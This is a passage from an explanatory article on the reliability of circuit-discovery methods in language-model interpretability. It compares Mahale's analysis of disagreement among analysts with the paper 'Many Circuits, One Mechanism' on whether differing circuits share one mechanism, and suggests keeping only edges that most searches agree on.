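The percentages depend on the design of the grid, which covers one model and one task. Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160M. The percentages also depend on the rule he devised to turn circuits into statements. Other boundaries between the size classes gave disagreement rates of 70% to 77%, so the exact boundaries matter little, but a different kind of statement could give quite different results. One of the four metrics accounts for 52% of the surviving circuits because so many circuits were rejected under the other three.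 The grid also gives every combination equal weight, although analysts would not use them all equally often. Some types of ablation measure different effects, so two analysts who reach different conclusions may be asking different questions and can both be right.

Publishing a plan in advance prevents selective reporting, but it doesn't ensure that a finding generalizes. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) also ran preregistered interventions, on the language model Mamba-2. It repeated 102 of its tests on a second collection of texts, and one of its findings held only for the first collection.

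### Different circuits for one mechanism

Two circuits can differ in their edges and still perform the same computation. ACDC, a widely used search method, goes through a network's edges and drops each one whose removal barely changes the output. If either of two edges is enough to preserve the output, the search drops whichever it tests first and must then keep the other. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that changing only the order of the heads within each layer led ACDC to substantially different circuits.

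*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether such differences matter. In its main task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" it should predict D. The paper ran ACDC on common words, rare words and others in between, three times for each of five conditions in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits. In the largest model, pairs of circuits from the same frequency band had an average Jaccard index of only 0.385, compared with 0.366 for pairs from different bands.

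The paper then took the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added those found for only one band. If the added edges were specialised, they should have raised accuracy mainly on that band. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on their own band.

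A further experiment showed that the test can detect real specialisation. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from a memorised table after another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. In these models, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

Mahale replies that his circuits are not interchangeable in this way. Pairs of them were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts, barely more than their accuracies would produce by chance. Their agreement scored 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Many Circuits* reports 78% to 93% agreement for its four larger models, but those circuits were right on about 88% to 96% of prompts, so they would agree on roughly 79% to 92% even if their errors were unrelated. On this measure, neither study shows that its circuits fail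 on the same prompts.

However, two circuits with unrelated errors could still contain the same central mechanism and fail on different prompts because each leaves out different supporting edges. Many of Mahale's smallest circuits were also right only about half the time. The transfer test in *Many Circuits* is better evidence about mechanisms, but Mahale did not run an equivalent.

*Many Circuits* used one search method and varied how common the words were, while Mahale varied the search method. Their results are compatible, and neither justifies inferring from edges alone whether two circuits are equivalent. Researchers can test equivalence by running each circuit on the prompts used to find the other.

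Mahale's concern about documentation would remain even if all his circuits reflected one mechanism, because one analyst would still tell a regulator that the behaviour lies in the early layers and another would say the late layers. *Many Circuits* suggests keeping only the edges that appear in most of several searches. In its copying task, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest. An analyst could apply the same rule across search methods and describe a location only if most of the methods find it.
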